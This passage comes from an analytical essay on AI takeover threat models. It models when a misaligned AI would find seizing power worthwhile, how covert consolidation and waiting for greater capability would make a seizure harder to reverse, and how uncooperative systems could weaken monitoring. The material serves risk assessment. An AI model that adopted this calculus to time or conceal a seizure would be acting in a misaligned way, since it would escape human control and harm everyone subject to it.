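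An AI that prepared in secret would already have lowered its hazard by the time anyone saw a seizure. Suppose the hazard halves every year and the AI started consolidating two years before it moved openly. If every removal would help humans, the point of no return comes 1.8 years after the visible seizure, rather than the 3.8 years it would take without the head start. If only one in five removals would help, the point of no return comes eight months before the visible seizure. Delays in detection also matter more when the hazard falls quickly. The Australian government waited 84 days to hear about an intrusion. A delay that long would make little difference to a hazard that halves every year, but a hazard that halves every month would fall to about a seventh in that time.

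Secret preparation is also risky for the AI. Until it moves openly, people can still switch it off and regain control at once. Their best chance to do so is therefore likely to come during this hidden period, though, as in *AI 2027*, they might not realize it.

### What an AI would weigh before trying

An AI able to plan a takeover could presumably also foresee the difficulty of keeping power. It might then wait until guarding that power was easier, bargain for something less, or never try. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a way to think about this choice in *When Should We Worry About AI Power-Seeking?* (2025), which develops his earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*.

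Carlsmith first sets out what an AI must be like for the question to arise. It must make and carry out plans, and it must consider seizing power as an option when it plans. It must also care about some outcome in the world that is far enough ahead for power to be useful. An AI that needs to finish a coding task in ten minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a month.

Such an AI then compares its best plan for gaining power with its best alternative. Five factors decide the comparison, and guarding affects most of them:

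| Factor | What it measures | How guarding costs would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How good the best alternative to seizing power is for the AI | Little direct effect |
| Ambition | How much the AI values the power it would have if it succeeded | Power is worth less if guards use up much of it or allies take a share |
| Inhibition | How much the AI dislikes what it would have to do on the way | Rises if securing power means years of violence |
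| Chance of success | How likely the AI is to get power and keep it | Falls, since losing power later is also a failure |
| Failure aversion | How bad a failed attempt would be for the AI | Rises if the winners would delete every copy |

Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She has about an even chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will spend the rest of her life on the run under a false name. Her decision depends less on how much she wants the money than on how much she wants it in those circumstances. An AI that had to guard its power against everyone for decades would be in a similar position.

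Carlsmith uses the framework to criticise the usual argument that an AI with almost any goal would seize power because power is useful for almost anything. He says this argument assumes an AI that can take over the world very easily and in many different ways, so that it can ignore the risk of failure and find a route that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do. If takeover is harder, the conclusion follows less easily. The earlier essay considers an AI that wants to make a single paperclip and might take over the world to make sure it has made one. If the attempt carried even a 1 per cent chance that somebody would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip, the plan would look much less attractive.

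The prospect of guarding a country for ten years wouldn't deter an AI that cared only about the next month. Such an AI might seize a data centre for some immediate purpose and make no arrangements to keep it. The need to guard therefore mainly deters AIs that would have guarded well, and a short-sighted AI might be both quicker to seize power and easier to remove.

### When guarding costs would be high enough to deter

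A model by Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, makes it possible to see how large these effects could be. In it, an AI earns a reward of 1 at every step until humans shut it down, which they do with probability *p* per step. It values a reward one step later at *γ* times a reward now. If it never challenges humans, its expected total is

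1 / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)).

If the AI takes over, it incurs a single cost *C* and collects its reward for ever from the next step, so a takeover is worth *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − *C*. The AI should take over if this is more than the total reward it expects without a takeover. For a patient AI with *γ* = 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, staying under human control is worth 50.25 and ruling is worth 99 before subtracting *C*. It should therefore accept any cost up to 48.75, or almost 49 steps' worth of reward. For a less patient AI with *γ* = 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of shutdown per step, the limit is about 3.7.

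Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that nobody can threaten the AI afterwards. The answer changes considerably if the AI can be removed and must guard its control. The table keeps the patient AI but adds a constant chance of removal at each step after the takeover and a share of its reward that it must spend on guarding.

| After the takeover | Value of ruling | Highest takeover cost worth paying |
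|---|---|---|
| No hazard and no guarding cost (Saklakov's case) | 99.0 | 48.8 |
| Guarding takes a fifth of the reward and removes all hazard | 79.2 | 28.9 |
| A 0.5% chance of removal per step, with no guarding cost | 65.9 | 15.6 |
| A 0.5% chance of removal per step, and guarding takes a fifth | 52.7 | 2.5 |
| A 1% chance of removal per step, with no guarding cost | 49.3 | None |

In the last row, the AI would exchange the danger of shutdown for an equal danger of being overthrown, so a takeover wouldn't be worthwhile even if it required no sacrifice. In the row above it, half that danger and a moderate guarding burden reduce what the AI was willing to give up for a takeover by about 95 per cent. Saklakov's broad conclusion is that misaligned AIs will almost always want to remove the threat of shutdown. That may be right, but whether it is rational for them to act on that desire depends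 heavily on what happens after they take control.

Saklakov also argues that if humans believe the AI loses nothing by attacking, they have a reason to shut it down first, and peace can't last. If both sides know that the AI would be worse off if it attacked, neither needs to act first. High guarding costs could therefore help keep the peace before a seizure, but only if humans could tell that the AI expected high costs.

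### Waiting and bargaining

In Saklakov's model the AI either attacks at once or never does, because waiting doesn't improve its chances. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complex if the AI grew more capable over time, which is the more realistic case. Suppose a takeover lowers the patient AI's payoff by 10, and that the AI would face a 0.5 per cent chance of removal per step if it attacked now but none if it waited ten steps. Attacking now is worth 55.9 to it, and never attacking is worth 50.3. Waiting ten steps and then attacking is worth 81.9, even though humans might shut it down in the meantime.

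The cost of guarding control may therefore delay a seizure without preventing it. The delay gives people more time to notice the danger and to build AI that is on their side. But if the AI does act, it will have chosen a time when it expects to keep control, so its hazard of losing control will start lower and probably fall faster. The seizures that happen would then be less reversible than the average seizure an AI could have attempted. The coup counts have a similar selection effect, because they include only the coups that plotters thought worth trying.

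This selection is weaker if the AI has to hurry. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month, or sees a rival about to overtake it, might seize power while guarding it still takes a lot of resources. Humans have the best reason to expect they could undo a seizure if it was rushed.

A bargain might also suit an AI that doubted it could keep what it seized. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each additional dollar less than the one before, then paying them to cooperate. Without such training, an AI with a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe might demand more than half of it. A sufficiently risk-averse AI with the same chance would accept a promise worth $394, or about 10 cents a day, even if it thought the chance of humans paying was only 51 per cent.

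The deal works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. Forethought accepts that an AI nearly certain of success would refuse. The difficulty of guarding seized control could change which AIs would refuse. Suppose an AI has a 90 per cent chance of seizing power and thinks the promise of payment is only 51 per cent likely to be kept. No sum would satisfy it. If it also had an even chance of losing power soon afterwards, its chance of lasting success would be 45 per cent, and an offer of about $214 would be enough under Forethought's formula. This calculation assumes that an AI gains nothing from ruling briefly, which would be wrong for one that could get what it wanted in a few weeks.

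Some AIs might never try to seize control, like Gans's paperclip-maker, which doesn't trust the specialist it would need to do so. But we can learn little from these cases about how long an AI that did seize control would keep it.

### Objections to the incentive argument

One commenter on Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, doubted that a misaligned AI would get much from any alternative to takeover, because its values would hardly overlap with ours and people couldn't credibly promise it a share of the future. If so, the satisfaction factor is close to zero. An AI with nothing to lose should then attempt a takeover however slim its chance of keeping power, and the cost of guarding that power wouldn't deter it. The same commenter expected that attempts to steer such an AI towards harmless plans would produce plans that looked harmless but tilted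 the situation in the AI's favour, which would be a form of covert consolidation.

Another commenter thought the framework made takeover look too attractive. The commenter argued that an AI could sell its labour, grow rich and buy an enormous number of paperclips legally. War is wasteful, and everyone else, including other AIs, has a reason to resist a would-be conqueror. Takeover therefore might not be worthwhile even if it were easy, since compromise may become more attractive as takeover becomes easier. The commenter also pointed out that most people live among others with different values without trying to conquer them.

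The historical point is weak, because hardly anyone has had a near-certain chance of conquering the world. A reply in the same discussion argued that Carlsmith's framework already includes these costs in how easy and how safe a takeover is. It also argued that people should worry about lawful takeovers. For example, AIs might spread an ideology so persuasive that people accepted starvation to feed a growing robot economy, or might lobby successfully to legalize factories that make the planet unliveable.

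If the second critic is right, violent seizures are less likely than many people fear, but a loss of control would be no easier to reverse. An AI that accumulated wealth and influence lawfully would have few enemies to guard against, since most people would see no reason to remove it. By the time they saw a reason, it might own much of what they needed to resist.

### How such an estimate can fail

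Forecasters can overestimate the hazard by counting the same challenger several times. Suppose they add up ten challengers, each with a hazard of 0.05 a year, to get a starting hazard of 0.5. If five of these are groups of copies that would all rebel for the same reason or not at all, those five should count as one challenger, and the total should be 0.3. In the first row of the table, the point of no return then comes after 3.1 years instead of 3.8. The number of independent challengers could be small even with many millions of AI agents. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that if a few companies each ran a million copies of their smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

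Correlation also affects *q*. The model stops at the first successful overthrow, but one AI might overthrow another several times. If each overthrow gave humans an independent 20 per cent chance of regaining control, three overthrows would give them about a 49 per cent chance. Carlsmith expects copies of the same AI model to be very similar in whether they are aligned, and expects some of that similarity to extend across companies that use similar training methods. If every rival had the same fault, humans' chance might stay near 20 per cent however many overthrows there were.

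Unseen consolidation is harder to correct for, because the signs may be ambiguous. In EleutherAI's model, the misbehaviour that observers detect usually rises with the true amount. But uncooperative systems also weaken the monitoring, and for every path on which humans keep control, there is an almost identical-looking one on which they lose it. A forecaster who counts from the first obvious sign of a takeover will tend to put the point of no return too late.

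The invented inputs are a problem even if each one is reasonable. A forecaster who gave equal odds to a hazard that halves every year and one that halves every month would do better to average the chances than the two dates in the table, giving more weight to the faster-falling hazard because a holder still in power is more likely to have had it. This method gives about 2.3 years, while averaging the dates gives 1.9.

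The estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the hazard's decline. If the hazard fell to 0.1 per cent a year and stayed there, somebody would eventually remove the holder, and with *q* at 1 the model would never reach a point of no return. But the average wait would be a thousand years, and the chance of removal within fifty years would be only 4.9 per cent. An estimate should therefore include a deadline by which humans would have to regain control. Risky upgrades complicate the estimate further, because each one could raise the hazard again after a long decline.

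Only a removal that restores human government counts as a recovery. The easiest mistake is to count a change of AI ruler as one, and it is nearly as easy to count any end of AI rule, but as Chin and colleagues note, one party can lose control without another gaining it. Suppose that of every ten removals, six would install another AI, two would leave nobody able to govern and two would restore a human government. If the hazard of removal halves every year, a forecaster who counts all ten as recoveries puts the point of no return at 3.8 years, and one who excludes only the new AI rulers puts it at 2.4. Counting only the two that restore a human government gives 1.3 years, the right answer on these figures.
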